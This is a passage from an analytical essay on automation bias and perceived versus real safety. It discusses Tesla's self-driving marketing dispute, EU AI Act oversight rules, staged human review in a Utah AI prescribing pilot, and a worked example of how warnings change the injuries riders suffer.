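Tesla has sued to overturn the decision. It argues that the DMV has no evidence that consumers were actually confused, and that everyone who buys or uses the features sees repeated warnings, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. The IIHS survey is some evidence that the name misleads people, but its respondents were drivers in general who were asked about a name, not Tesla buyers who had seen the warnings. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out a separate order that had let Californian customers bring class-action claims over Tesla's self-driving marketing (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)).

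It isn't clear that the new names have made anyone drive more carefully. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January. Buyers who want automatic steering now have a reason to pay $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which does more of the driving. If the added automation makes them watch the road less, it could cancel out any benefit from the clearer name.

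### Rules for the people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard or override the output.

Knowing that AI can be wrong is probably weak protection on its own. Errors planted in a chatbot's answers misled doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on evaluating AI output. The EU AI Act has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data: in most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person would wrongly accept 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. The second check adds no protection if both people assume the system is right.

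### Loosening checks in stages

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend matching the amount of checking to the stakes. An AI agent could take low-risk actions alone, but would need a person's confirmation for medium-risk actions and an independent check for high-risk ones. The amount of checking can also depend on the system's record.

A pilot in Utah combines the two. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample.

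The 3/*n* rule, which earlier gave the plausible injury rate on a street with no recorded injuries, also applies here. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500 cases, it could be as high as 0.6%. That is reasonable evidence for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using if it irritates the skin, but far too little for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

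These limits assume the physicians would have noticed a mistake. The pilot's organizers could test this by planting a few wrong prescriptions that never reach patients.

A weekly sample can also be slow to reveal a new problem. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20 of them, and a software update makes 1% of prescriptions wrong. The chance that a week's sample contains a mistake is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), so physicians would take five or six weeks on average to find one. By then, about 11 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The system should therefore return to an earlier stage after any major update, since its record comes from the old version.

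### A candidate objective

These remedies suggest a more precise version of the aim to make people safe while treating felt safety separately. A developer could choose the design that minimizes

$$\sum_a E_a \times r_a$$

where *a* covers everything people end up doing, including the alternatives they switch to. *E* is how much of each activity they do and *r* is its risk, both measured after they have responded to the system. A car that makes its driver less watchful gets no credit for safety it has on paper.

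The developer would also measure how safe people feel and publish the result, but would not add it to the score. Otherwise, the developer could improve the score by reassuring people instead of preventing injuries. The developer could still use the separate measure to see when people are frightened and try to help them.

The developer could change how safe people feel only through signals that vary with the real hazard:

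$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{calmer signal}) < P(\text{harm} \mid \text{more alarming signal})$$

This condition rules out a "safety checked" label on every route, but allows one that appears only on routes with fewer injuries. Taken literally, it would also ban comfortable seats, because they may make passengers feel safer whatever the risk. It therefore has to apply only to things people treat as evidence about danger, and designers will disagree about some of them. For example, a smooth ride is both a comfort and a sign that the car detected the hazard early.

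A harder case is when an accurate warning frightens people into doing something more dangerous. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company's driverless taxis injure 2 people per 100,000 trips on a rainy night, twice their usual rate, while people who drive themselves injure 8. That night, 100,000 people want a ride, and the company has four options.

| What riders hear | Take the taxi | Drive | Stay at home | Injuries from taxi trips | All injuries |
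|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "The risk is double tonight" | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| "Double tonight, but a quarter of the risk of driving" | 85,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| "No service tonight" | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 7.2 |

If the company counts only injuries from its own trips, suspending the service looks best, although it leads to more than three times as many injuries as any honest alternative that mentions driving. The objective avoids this mistake because it includes injuries to people who drive instead. To use it, the company would have to find out what people do after they cancel, for example by surveying them or by testing different wordings on randomly chosen riders.

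The short warning is accurate but leaves out the comparison riders need. Adding it cuts injuries from 3.6 to 2.1. Saying nothing results in slightly fewer, at 2.0, so it would be the better choice if the only goal were to minimize harm.

Whether the condition on signals allows silence depends on what riders infer from silence. If the company usually warns them about fog and ice, they will assume that a night without a warning is normal, and silence in heavy rain would mislead them. If it never gives warnings, they will infer nothing from silence, and the condition allows it. But 10,000 people would have stayed at home if they had known, so the company would be withholding information they could use to protect themselves. The objective therefore also needs a rule that developers must disclose dangers people could reasonably avoid. In this example the rule adds 0.1 injuries per 100,000 would-be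 riders, but it would be much harder to defend if it added several deaths.

The result also depends on riders believing the comparison. If they dismiss it as advertising, they may react as they would to the short warning, and injuries would rise towards 3.6. The company could cite an independent body's crash rates instead of its own, but that body would need the mileage figures that IIHS is asking regulators to collect.
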